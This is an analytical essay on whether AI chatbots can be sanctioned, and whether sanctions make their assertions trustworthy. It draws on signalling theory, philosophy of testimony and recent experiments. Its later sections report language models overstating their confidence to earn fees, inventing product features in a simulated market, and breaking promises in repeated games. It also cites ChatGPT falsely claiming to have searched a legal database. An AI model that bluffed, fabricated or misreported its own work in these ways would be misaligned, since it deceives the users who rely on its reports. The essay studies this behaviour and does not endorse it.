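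Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock with the sparrow. A male sparrow's black bib takes almost no energy to grow, and a larger one indicates a better fighter. Other sparrows can test the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen has no such test, since a male's genetic quality shows only later, in the health of his offspring. She has to rely on a signal too demanding for a weak male to produce. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals to be easy to produce where interests agree or hearers can check the claim, and demanding elsewhere. They expect people to turn to demanding signals with strangers they will meet only once, about qualities nobody can verify, or when a liar would gain more from the lie than he would lose from the expected punishment.

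Human language could hardly stay honest the way the peacock's tail does, by being a burden to produce, because people build sentences out of reusable words. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food by naming an item and a number. Saying "two" would have to be burdensome enough to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, but then it would be too burdensome to use for apples. Hearers who punish liars can attach the penalty to the whole sentence, so the individual words don't have to be a burden to say.

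Penalties deter dishonesty with little burden on honest speakers only if hearers seldom punish honest statements by mistake. Suppose an honest statement brings the sanction with probability f, perhaps because the hearer misunderstood it. An honest speaker then expects to lose fS, so the threat deters a lie only if the gain from it is no more than (q − f)S. If q is 0.1 and f is 0.05, mistaken sanctions halve the deterrent effect, and honest speakers expect to lose 0.05S per statement. Lachmann and colleagues expect such penalties to favour precise and careful language.

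Their result also weakens one of Graham's arguments. Bruner notes that Graham wrongly assumed that a handicap must be costly to honest signallers too. Green's later chapter *Assertion and Convention* more modestly calls assertion "analogous" to a handicap. It is more useful for a hearer to ask whether the penalty for lying depends on her catching the speaker. A liar loses credibility only if he is caught, but he can feel guilty either way, which is why Bruner calls guilt "handicap-like". In the condition for a single lie, guilt is a sanction with q equal to 1. It can keep the man in the queue honest even though he will never see the woman again, if he would feel bad enough about lying.

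### Mistakes and the cost of care

A sincere mistake brings the speaker no gain for a penalty to cancel, so a penalty can reduce mistakes only by making care worthwhile.

Suppose a pharmacist can look up a drug combination at a cost k in time and trouble, and that this lowers her chance of giving a wrong answer by Δ. If a wrong answer costs her S with probability q, looking it up saves her ΔqS on average. She will do it only if

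k ≤ ΔqS

Suppose the check costs her the equivalent of $2 and lowers her error rate from 5% to 1%, so that Δ is 0.04. The penalty must then be at least $100 if q is 0.5, and at least $2,500 if q is 0.02. At q = 0.5, a $4 penalty would be enough to deter a lie that gains her $2. The penalty needed to make her check is 25 times as large because a lie is always false, while skipping the check produces only one extra false answer in 25. A penalty that deters lying may therefore do very little to deter guessing.

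Larger penalties also discourage people from answering. With q at 0.5 and a penalty of $100, a careless answer costs the pharmacist $2.50 on average. A careful answer costs her the same, $2 for the check and an average of 50 cents for the errors that remain. If answering is worth less than $2.50 to her, she does better to say nothing, even though a careful answer would be right 99% of the time. An employer could waive the penalty for pharmacists who had checked, which would lower the cost of a careful answer to $2, but somebody would then have to find out who had checked.

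Speakers can also answer while committing themselves to less. According to Green, someone who asserts something must give strong reasons for it if challenged, while someone who offers a conjecture needs only some justification, and someone who makes a sheer guess needs none. All three are wrong if what they said is false. Penalties give an unsure pharmacist a reason to say she is unsure, rather than sound certain, only if hearers penalise a wrong guess less than a wrong assertion.

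### What deterrence requires

A speaker with a strong conscience may be honest and careful without any outside threat. For other speakers, a penalty for false statements works only if all of these conditions hold:

1. **Someone detects the falsehood.** This is likelier for a car's mileage, which a driver can measure every time she fills the tank, than for most advice about health.

2. **Someone traces it to the speaker.** In the formulas, q combines this with detection. If hearers notice half of all falsehoods and can trace a tenth of those to their source, q is only 0.05.

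3. **People remember it.** A court can impose its penalty once and be done, but a loss of trust lasts only as long as hearers, or the people and records they consult, connect the speaker with what he said.

4. **The penalty matters to whoever controls the output.** Suppose a call-centre worker reads out a false statement that her employer wrote. Customers can shout at her, and the employer can even dismiss her, but the next worker will read out the same statement unless the employer loses something too.

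5. **That party can improve the output.** A liar can do so by telling the truth, and a careless speaker by checking. A speaker who can't find the answer can only improve by declining to give one, and for that he has to know which of his answers are likely to be wrong.

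## Whether an AI system can be sanctioned

A penalty deters only a speaker who has something to lose. A man who answers a stranger's question in a pharmacy queue risks little, but he would mind if his friends stopped believing him. Some philosophers think nothing matters to a chatbot in this way, and conclude that it can't make assertions.

### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

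Roughly, an output has a descriptive function if it is there to describe things correctly. On Graham's feedback account, a thing's function is a beneficial effect that helps explain why the thing persists. Pumping blood, for example, helps explain why animals still have hearts. The outputs of a model that has only learned to predict text lack a descriptive function. But if developers fine-tune the model for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to its sources), the truth of its earlier outputs helps explain why it produces its current ones. Butlin and Viebahn accept that such a model may meet the descriptive-function requirement.

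They require sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice with its own norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on assertion, calls accounts of this kind normative and contrasts them with descriptive ones. Somebody who thinks that asserting is simply expressing a belief has no obvious reason to require sanctions. The philosopher Peter Pagin compares assertion to chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. For Butlin and Viebahn, the norms of assertion are in force for a speaker only if others can sanction it for breaking them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions this involves:

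1. Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the tracking condition, since people can record how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some may also be sensitive to being tracked, because human ratings during fine-tuning shape their later answers. This sensitivity is fairly limited, because the raters and the later users are mostly different people, and a user can stop believing a chatbot without affecting what it tells anyone else.

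To show why the third condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its accuracy, and their tracking affects it. Yet it seems wrong to say that they punish it, or that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees. Butlin and Viebahn suggest this is because nothing can be good or bad for a thermometer.

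Butlin and Viebahn reach the same conclusion about LaMDA, a Google language model, and Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind. Raters can mark down the answers, but a low mark can't harm the systems because they have no interests. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They saw little reason to think that the chatbots of the time did either. The man in the queue easily meets the requirement, even though this particular customer can hardly hurt him, because it is enough that hearers in general can sanction him.

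The thermometer example doesn't isolate interests very well. Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer also can't defend or explain a reading, can't switch from stating facts to telling a story, and understands nothing. Any of these could be why it doesn't seem to assert. They think people would become less sure that it asserts nothing if it gained the missing abilities one by one. A better test would use a speaker that lacks only interests, but that is roughly how Butlin and Viebahn describe a chatbot, so the test case would be the one in dispute.

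### Assertion by degrees, by proxy or in pretence

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who has taken a few unsteady steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker, and they think speech has similar in-between cases. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be doing some of what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. But she may barely understand the word, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. She can still learn when an adult tells her that the animal she called a dinosaur is a rhinoceros.

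They find a similar mixture in chatbots, which often defend their statements, give reasons and retract what they can't support. Chatbots may also have something like beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting that activity made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. On this view, a chatbot that meets two of the three conditions for sanctions is partly sanctionable, as one would expect of a proto-asserter.

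Mitchell Green and J. G. Michel object that asserting, like promising or betting, doesn't come in degrees. Williams and Bayne answer that a child would then have to become able to assert all at once, which they find less plausible. They seem to be right about children. But a toddler normally grows into someone who minds when people stop believing her, and nothing comparable need happen to a chatbot as it improves. Being a proto-asserter also indicates little about reliability. A chatbot may know far more about dinosaurs than a toddler and still be no closer to full assertion.

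*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recommends changing the theory of assertion instead. Philosophers built their accounts around human beings, and leaving out the features peculiar to humans might produce a notion that also fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to develop this broader theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones. A theory designed to include machines would also leave a hearer unsure whether it had dropped the features she relied on.

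Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that when a machine speaks, someone else may be asserting through it. This is proxy assertion, and the person responsible is called the principal. Nickel compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel thinks that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Proxy assertion fits some cases well, such as Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system sends out.

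The principal is much harder to identify when a general-purpose chatbot answers a question about combining cold remedies. No employee of the company wrote the answer, and probably none has considered that combination of medicines. The company may not endorse everything its chatbot produces, and the user can hardly be the principal of an answer to her own question.

Williams and Bayne raise a further difficulty for the proxy account, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a channel, so the author of the script makes the assertion. A spokesperson who is free to choose her own words, however, makes her own claims about what her principal thinks, and others can sanction her if she gets that wrong. Chatbots compose too much of what they produce to be mere channels. But if a chatbot is like the spokesperson, it needs the abilities that the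 proxy account was meant to make unnecessary.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe in which the text is a prop. Such a game can still teach people facts, as talk of Orion's belt can. When Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk alone to ELIZA, the early chatbot he had written, he thought she must be suffering from a delusion. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was imagining a conversation, much as a theatregoer weeps for Caesar without believing that anyone has been killed.

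Mallory also holds that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, since most theories tie meaning to intentions, conventions or causal links that the programs lack. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects this. It argues that the rules of English give the sentences their content regardless of what produced them, which is why critics can call so many of them false or misleading. Users also call them false, and Mallory has to explain this by saying that users take a claim out of the game and compare it with the world. Reynolds notes that the same words can be correct within such a game and false outside it. He also reports that Ruyant holds a similar view but limits it to systems that aren't trained on direct input from the world.

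Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's make-believe account puts chatbots in the same class as calculators. Mallory says the two differ in how good they are as props, but Williams and Bayne think there is more to the difference. No one can sanction a fictional character for a real mistake, so on Mallory's account a user who wants to complain has to look for somebody outside the fiction.

### Nobody to answer for the answer

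Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that users may find nobody to hold responsible. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that runs the household's appliances and learns its owner's habits. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, because Alexa is only its proxy. But if she tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six, Alexa answers "Ok, sure!", and she comes home to a cold dinner, Amazon can reply that the device isn't defective, that it is still learning, as the manual warned, and that no engineer controlled or could have predicted what it did.

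A person who tells someone that the bank is open on Sunday is responsible to that listener for its being true, and owes him an apology or an excuse if it isn't. Such obligations are part of what it is to state or promise something. Löhr thinks that users can't make sense of Alexa's replies without describing them as statements and promises, so they can't help holding Alexa to them. Since Alexa doesn't seem capable of being responsible for its replies, and nobody else is responsible for them, there is a "speech act responsibility gap". People must either broaden their notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, or accept that chatbots don't speak and that we have no language for what they do. Löhr prefers to broaden the notion.

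This story places too little blame on Amazon. Its engineers couldn't foresee this particular cold dinner, but they could foresee that a device that was still learning would sometimes fail to turn on an oven, and Amazon sold it anyway. A company has even less excuse if its chatbot doesn't keep learning from users, because it can test the exact model they will use. The remaining gap in responsibility is mostly personal, since a company can pay for a ruined dinner but didn't make the remark and can't really take it back.

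People use words like "says" even when there is no speaker to hold responsible. They say that a printer "says" the ink is low, an example from *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025), but nobody expects the printer to justify itself.

Almotahari thinks that chatbots can't assert because they can't cooperate. People who cooperate in a conversation have what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. If one partner in a joint activity has this respect, the other is freeloading unless he returns it. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it some consideration. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it nothing, whereas someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation.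 Almotahari concludes that chatbots have no such respect for anyone. He suggests that users owe them nothing because rudeness can't harm a chatbot the way it harms a person, who may feel small.

This brings Almotahari close to Butlin and Viebahn, since both arguments depend on the idea that nothing anyone does to a chatbot is bad for it. But he relies on ordinary manners as evidence, and manners may be a poor guide. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat AI systems as informants when they ask about facts, but stop when doing so would give them moral obligations, as when a system describes its own inner states. People may feel free to close the tab partly because that feeling is convenient. That would weaken Almotahari's evidence without showing that he is wrong. He also explains why some users feel they should be polite to chatbots, comparing them to players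 who dislike being cruel to a dog in a video game even though they know there is no dog.

### Whether the answer deserves less belief

None of this shows that the woman in the pharmacy should believe her chatbot any less. Almotahari himself says chatbots might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks and macaques' signals do. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who learns that no live person is speaking still has a good basis for believing the train times.

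A thermometer's reading is credible for the same reason. Sanctions are often involved indirectly, because the manufacturer would lose money if its thermometers were wrong, but they aren't essential. Nobody made a tree's rings, and nobody would be held responsible if they were misleading, yet a forester who counts 80 of them has excellent evidence that the tree is about 80 years old.

Under the odds rule, a person's and a machine's answers deserve the same credence if both have the same rates of true and false answers on the same kind of question, whether or not either can be sanctioned. The threat of a sanction matters only if it changes those rates or is evidence about them for a hearer who doesn't know them.

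Before a listener has tested a source, she can infer quite a lot about its reliability from whether it can be sanctioned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful sources are right 95% of the time and careless ones 60%, and that nine in ten sources that people can sanction are careful, compared with half of those they can't. Before testing either kind, she should expect a sanctionable source to be right 91.5% of the time and an unsanctionable one 77.5%. If one of each then gets 19 out of 20 test questions right, she should expect about 95% from both. So the lack of sanctions is a reason to trust an untested source less by default, but it stops mattering once the source has a good record on similar questions.

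A good track record can mislead if the conditions that produced it change. A car dealer who has been honest for years because he feared his customers' gossip may lie in the week before he retires. A thermometer can drift, but its accuracy doesn't depend on fear. A chatbot can become less accurate without any change in its motives, for instance when engineers replace the model, so its users need fresh tests more than they need it to fear sanctions.

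Complaints improve the feedback-button thermometer's readings mechanically, although the device cannot mind them. Among people, complaints usually improve behaviour because people mind them. But fear for her reputation may also lead a pharmacist to hide a mistake, whereas a thermometer has no motive to hide one. A system's interests therefore matter to a hearer's credence only if they affect its assertions to her.

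In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) tries to describe belief of this kind without treating the machine as a person. He finds that standard theories require a testifier to have intentions, to be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and to be someone a hearer can trust in the full sense. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with none of these requirements. To qualify, the output must state a claim or let the hearer infer one, an AI system must have generated it with no other person directly involved, and receiving it must feel much like hearing from a human. One of his examples is a virtual assistant that used World Health Organization data to report that 2,414,347,324 doses of Covid vaccine had been administered by 21 June 2021.

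On Freiman's definition, the hearer obtains knowledge if the claim is also true. That is too generous, because a chatbot that correctly guessed the number of doses would qualify. The assistant's answer deserves belief because the figure came from the data, which the definition doesn't require. The definition needs a condition about reliability. A condition about responsibility wouldn't fix it, since an accountable person can also make a lucky guess.

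Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) shows how to look for a connection between what a language model says about itself and what is true of it. Language models often deny having minds. Šekrst followed two families of models through 66 stages of their early training and searched four collections of training text. The stock denial was almost absent from the huge body of text the models were trained on first, but common in the small, selected set of example dialogues that developers used later. The wording therefore appears to come from those dialogues and not from anything the models detected in themselves. On her account, whether such statements are evidence depends on what they refer to and what caused them. Punishing a model for a false denial wouldn't by itself create the connection.

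According to Reynolds, a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony but not a witness's standing, because it takes no responsibility for them. They support belief only if the corrections people made to them survive training. He predicts that general patterns will survive better than the identity of a source or the evidence against a claim. If he is right, a chatbot might repeat a medical finding without the later retraction. This loss of information would be a good reason to have less confidence in what a chatbot says, whether or not it can suffer for its mistakes.

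### What users lose without a speaker

A hearer may want more from a speaker than a true sentence. What Paul Faulkner calls affective trust, for instance, includes expecting the speaker to be moved by the hearer's dependence on him. Annette Baier wrote that a thing can disappoint someone but cannot betray her trust as a person can. Someone who believes a chatbot because of its record of accuracy has evidence for her belief, but no one has given her their word that it is true.

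A user can still ask a chatbot for its reasons, and chatbots are good at giving them. But those reasons may be unrelated to how the chatbot reached its answer. ChatGPT, for example, falsely told a lawyer that it had looked up the cases it gave him in a legal database. A pharmacist who invented a database search would risk her job, so there is some reason to believe her account even before anyone checks it. A chatbot's account should be believed only if tests have shown that such accounts are usually accurate.

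It is also hard to hold a chatbot to what it said. Two customers may get opposite answers about the same two medicines, and neither can accuse it of breaking a commitment, because it made none that lasts from one conversation to the next. In one of Löhr's examples, Alexa gives a user in Amsterdam the time of a film in Hong Kong, then promises to be more careful. Like a chatbot's apology, this promise is worth nothing unless fewer errors follow, whereas a person's promise is worth something even before she improves, because it gives her hearer a right to complain if she doesn't.

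Blame is the hardest sanction to replace. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, never the computer. With a chatbot, many people could be to blame, including those who selected the training text, rated the answers or decided to release the product. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands", following Helen Nissenbaum, who noted that the people whose decisions led to a mishap are often not its most visible cause. Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility. Courts have to divide it, but a user with a small complaint is unlikely to go to court.

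The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that whoever publishes the text should be responsible for it. People should stake some of their reputation on what they publish, so that readers can keep track of who is reliable about what. An author falsifies that record if she publishes a chatbot's text under her own name and then, when it turns out to be false, explains that it was only machine output. Readers also need to trace claims to their origin. If Bob calls Alice a cheat and Carol calls her a liar, David may think he has two witnesses against her, when both are repeating what Eve said. This mistake is very easy to make with text that a model has blended from unnamed sources, and less easy when the system cites its sources.

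The essay goes further and claims that such text can't serve as testimony at all, because readers want contact with the mind behind the words. That seems right for a personal letter or an attempt at a new idea, but too strong for a leaflet about cold remedies. A pharmacist might have a language model draft the leaflet, check each line against the manufacturers' data, and print it under her name. The essay predicts that anyone who checked so carefully would end up rewriting a good deal, and concedes that its objection weakens the more she rewrites. But even if she found nothing to change, she would have staked her reputation on every line, and a customer could ask her to defend it, so the leaflet would be a proxy assertion with her as its clear principal.

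A user who gets a false answer from a chatbot has no person to go back to who made the claim. The company that runs the chatbot comes closest, but nobody there read the answer before the user did.

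## Reputation as a penalty for false output

Losing customers matters to the company that runs a chatbot, even if nothing matters to the chatbot itself. If people stop using a chatbot that gives them false answers, the company has a reason to make it accurate, and users could count on that reason without deciding whether the chatbot asserts anything. But the penalty has a serious weakness, because a user who sees a failure has to work out whether somebody misled her or was merely unlucky.

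### An agent that reports its own confidence

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who decides, task by task, whether to give a job to an AI agent or do it herself. Their example is a software engineer with a list of features to build. Each task goes as follows:

1. The agent privately learns its chance of success, which is either high or low. A more able agent gets easy tasks more often.
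2. It reports high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees.
3. The user decides whether to delegate. If she does, she pays the agent a fee whether or not it succeeds.
4. If she delegated, she sees the result and revises her opinion of the agent's honesty and ability. If she did the work herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done.

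Let r be what the finished job is worth to her, e the cost of her own effort, and c the agent's fee, which is less than e. Her own work always succeeds, so it leaves her with r − e. An agent that succeeds with probability ρ leaves her with ρr − c on average. She does better to delegate when ρ is above

ρ* = 1 − (e − c)/r

Suppose a finished feature is worth $100 to the engineer, building it herself costs her $40 in time and trouble, and the agent charges $10. Delegating saves her $30, so it is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is at least ρ* = 0.7. If the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, she should delegate the easy ones and keep the hard ones. An honest agent tells her which tasks are easy, and if half of them are, that information is worth an average of $10 per task.

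A strategic agent gains by calling hard tasks easy, because it then collects the $10 fee for them too. Only the risk of losing later fees could restrain it. If that risk kept every agent honest and the user knew it, she would assume that any job that failed after a high report was one of the 10% of easy tasks that fail. An agent could then call a hard task easy, collect the fee and probably fail without being penalized, because she would detect the failure but not the lie. Strategic agents would therefore bluff, and she would be wrong to presume that they were honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that their game has no equilibrium in which strategic agents always report truthfully.

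She can protect herself by assuming that every strategic agent always reports high confidence. If half of all agents are honest, a report of high confidence means a 70% chance of success, which is her threshold for delegating. If fewer are honest, she should stop delegating, and the honest agents lose her business too.

How much an agent risks by bluffing depends on how much she already trusts it. If her trust would survive a failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future work. If one failure would end her trust, the agent weighs the current fee against a 70% chance of losing later ones. In the example, it bluffs on only some hard tasks if all its future work with her is worth more than about 1.4 times the current fee, and on every hard task otherwise. It can't stop completely, because she would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and bluffing would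 again carry no risk.

Making the agent still more patient changes only how often the user forgives a failure, and doesn't further reduce the bluffing. Similarly, harsher punishment in Bruner's model made Betty check less without making Alf more honest. The agent bluffs more when the user trusts it more, because a trusting user blames more failures on luck. High default trust would therefore weaken the penalty that might have justified that trust.

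An agent can also protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. The user then does the task herself, so she never sees the agent fail. If the task is hard, the low report is honest. If the task is easy, reporting low confidence helps the agent only in unusual cases, and never when the user thinks at least half of agents are honest.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not come from ignorance of its abilities. They repeated the test with 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight placed on the current fee. On average, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so nearly all its false reports overstated its chance of success.

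The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so on 72% of hard tasks in conditions where a strategic agent should bluff on all of them. It stated, on average, a 68% chance that the user would accept a high report, although she was certain to accept it. It also expected to earn less than half of the next fee when her future business was guaranteed. The risk to its reputation may have restrained the model a little, but partly because the model overestimated that risk, so a model that predicted users better would probably have bluffed more.

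In the engineer's case, even 56% would be too much. If every agent reported as this model did, a high report would mean only a 68% chance of success. That is just below her 70% threshold, so she should ignore the reports and build everything herself.

The researchers also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chance of being right. When they asked for its confidence directly, the model gave an average of 82% and answered 73% of the questions correctly. When it played the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% were right inside it. A user who saw only the stated confidence could not tell which accuracy rate applied.

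To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues paired a simulated user with an agent that reported as the model had in the first test. They compared the user's gains from this agent with the gains from a perfectly honest one. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of the possible gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss could not be recovered, because the reports no longer distinguished hard tasks from easy ones well enough. A user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could have avoided only the rest.

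A larger share of high-ability agents reduced the harm but did not remove it. When all agents were strategic, the trusting user was worse off than with no agent at all unless at least 64% of them were of high ability. Even when all of them were, she lost 36% of what honest reports would have brought her. When more than 73% were of high ability, however, she did better than a user who understood the bluffing but underestimated the agents' ability.

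These figures come from one language model playing a role in which fees counted as its earnings. They indicate what such a model does when given this incentive, and fine-tuning for users' approval might create a similar incentive by accident. They don't show that chatbots exaggerate in this way whenever a company earns money from them. The user was also a formula that updates its beliefs perfectly, which no human does.

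The assumption that the agent earns its fee regardless of the result describes a chatbot subscription quite well. Paying the agent only when it succeeds would not stop it from bluffing in the last period, since a 30% chance of $10 on a hard task is still better than nothing. The agent would have to lose something when it failed. With the figures above, a charge of $4.30 for each failure would remove the gain from bluffing on hard tasks, and the agent would still earn about $8.57 on average from an easy task.

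The model's limit to two periods matters more. Arghal and colleagues treat the second period as standing for everything that comes later, which captures how much an agent values the future but not how much a user could learn from a long record. In the example, an honest agent fails on one in ten of the tasks it calls easy, while an agent that bluffs on every hard task fails on four in ten. One failure could easily be bad luck, but after 50 delegated tasks, the difference between about five failures and about 20 would be obvious to anyone counting. A reputation built on many results can therefore deter bluffing more than this model allows, if users see the failures and keep count.

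### Markets where nobody can check

Buyers often never learn that a claim was false, so they can't count failures. Someone who buys "organic" cotton sheets, for example, has no practical way to test them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market, in which language models ran competing shops and wrote the product listings. The products came from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. The researchers showed each shop some of a product's true features and withheld the rest, then measured what share of the features the shop added had no support in the full record.

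Competition made the shops fabricate a great deal, with rates of 63–80% across the four models even when they were instructed to be honest. Rewording the instruction as an ethical appeal or a checklist made little difference. Only a warning about damage to the shop's reputation reduced fabrication much, and only in two of the models.

Complaints were the market platform's only evidence of false claims. They came from some of the misled buyers and, by mistake, from a few satisfied ones. Complaints lowered a shop's star rating, which reduced its sales. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that applied only when complaints exceeded the rate an honest shop would normally attract. They made it harsher for shops with higher ratings because they assumed that buyers examine trusted shops' claims less closely. The penalty was about 4.6 times as severe at the highest rating as at the lowest.

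The reputation penalty protected buyers without the mistaken sanctions on honest shops that penalties usually bring. Honest shops kept all their sales, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties tested. Buyers suffered less harm partly because low-rated shops sold less. A reputation system can therefore reduce harm by sending customers elsewhere, even if it never makes anyone more honest.

Shops penalised with lower ratings and sales went on inventing features at almost the same rate as shops that faced no penalty. Their behaviour changed only when the researchers added a short note after each fall in the rating, reminding the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have lowered them. Fabrication then fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. The shops started fabricating again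 once their ratings recovered, unless the reminder stayed in place.

Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because shops that could lie without losing sales never received the note and kept lying. That description is doubtful, because when a version of the note appeared in every round, it made even those shops more honest. The reminder may therefore explain much of the increase in honesty, with lost sales serving mainly to trigger it. A human shopkeeper who saw customers leave would think about why without a reminder.

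The penalty also requires misled buyers to complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones, because otherwise the platform can't tell liars from honest sellers. Chatbot users seldom notice errors that nobody points out, so false answers may often draw hardly more complaints than true ones.

### Promises between agents

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for how often language models break promises to one another when no reputation is at stake. Nine models played six games once each, in groups of three to five. The researchers assigned each player a public promise about its next move, and the player could then privately choose a different move. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, though breaking an assigned promise is not quite the same as lying.

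In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same team then let agents choose their own promises and play for ten rounds. In each round, groups of five agents planned a move privately, announced a move publicly and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and gave one another trust scores from 1 to 5, which they could consult in the next round. In one game the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each could gain by promising to order a cheap meal and then ordering an expensive one. The table gives some results for groups of identical models.

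| Game | Model | Promises broken in the first round | Promises broken later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a bill | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| Splitting a bill | GPT-5.2 | 90–100% | 90–100% throughout |
| Contributing to a shared fund | GPT-5.2 | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth round |
| Contributing to a shared fund | Llama 4 Maverick | 83–91% | 83–91% throughout |
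| Fishing in a shared lake | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 41% in the last round |
| Volunteering for an unpopular job | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 33–38% from about the fifth round |

Promise-breaking fell steeply in some games, stayed near its maximum in others and rose in one, and the same model could show all three patterns. In the worst cases, agents had privately planned to break more than 90% of the promises they broke, so they had not simply changed their minds after hearing the other agents.

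Every group had trust scores. Without comparison groups that played ten rounds with no record of past conduct, nobody can say how much reputation contributed where honesty improved. Some of the change may have come from the agents learning that false promises earned them nothing. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the bill-splitting game together, both at first promised to order a cheap meal and then ordered an expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully said they would order the expensive meal. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although they behaved as selfishly as before and earned exactly the same.

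A record of lying also does no harm to a liar whose victim keeps believing the lies. When four Claude agents falsely promised to order cheap meals, the single Llama agent playing with them kept ordering cheaply in response. It earned an average of 0.02 points per round while they earned 2.62, and the gap persisted for all ten rounds. But some false promises hurt nobody. Llama agents playing among themselves broke 98% of their promises at the restaurant, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one.

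In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) varied what agents knew about each other's records. The agents built up industry and armies, could attack their neighbours, and shared a natural resource whose collapse would ruin everyone. They could declare their next attacks, truthfully or not, and some also learned how well their neighbours' earlier declarations had matched their actions. Agents lied even without permission. Access to these records slowed the loss of the shared resource, but the researchers emphasise a fall in lying that came when agents could see how much of the resource was left.

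Non-binding messages can affect language models even when no penalty backs them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that small models changed their moves far less often from round to round when they could send each other messages first, though it measured steadiness, not truthfulness. Together, these experiments give only weak support to the idea that reputation alone makes a language model truthful. The four models in the market study were also fairly old by 2026, and newer ones may connect lost sales with false claims more readily.

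### From a false answer to lost revenue

A chatbot that advises on cold remedies has no star rating of its own, so the threat of a damaged reputation has to deter its provider instead. A false answer costs the provider money only if a user notices it, blames the provider, and then leaves or persuades other people to leave.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users notice one false answer in ten, blame the provider for half of those, and give up the chatbot after one in 20 of the errors they blame it for. If each user brings in $60 a year and stays away for a year, the average false answer costs the provider 15 cents. Now suppose that better checking adds one cent to the cost of every answer and prevents one false answer per 50 answers. Each error prevented then costs 50 cents, so the checking doesn't pay. It would pay if publicity led four other users to leave for every one who left on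 their own, because a false answer would then cost 75 cents.

The low figure for noticing is meant to be realistic. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three responses to a false answer that researchers often conflate: being sceptical of it, verifying it, and relying on it in a decision. Someone can suspect an answer is false and still use it because checking is a nuisance, in which case the provider hears nothing about it.

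BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) found a similar gap between attitudes and habits. Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults in May 2025 and measured how quickly they agreed with statements, to capture their immediate reactions. By this measure, 64% thought it important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% would question the information in an AI summary.

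The survey's most useful finding is that people blamed several parties for an error in an AI news summary, including some that hadn't written the summary.

| Party | Share who put much of the fault on it | Share who said it should ensure accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology | 20% | not reported |
| AI providers | 18% | 36% |
| Government or regulators | not reported | 31% |
| News providers named in the summary | 13% | 23% |

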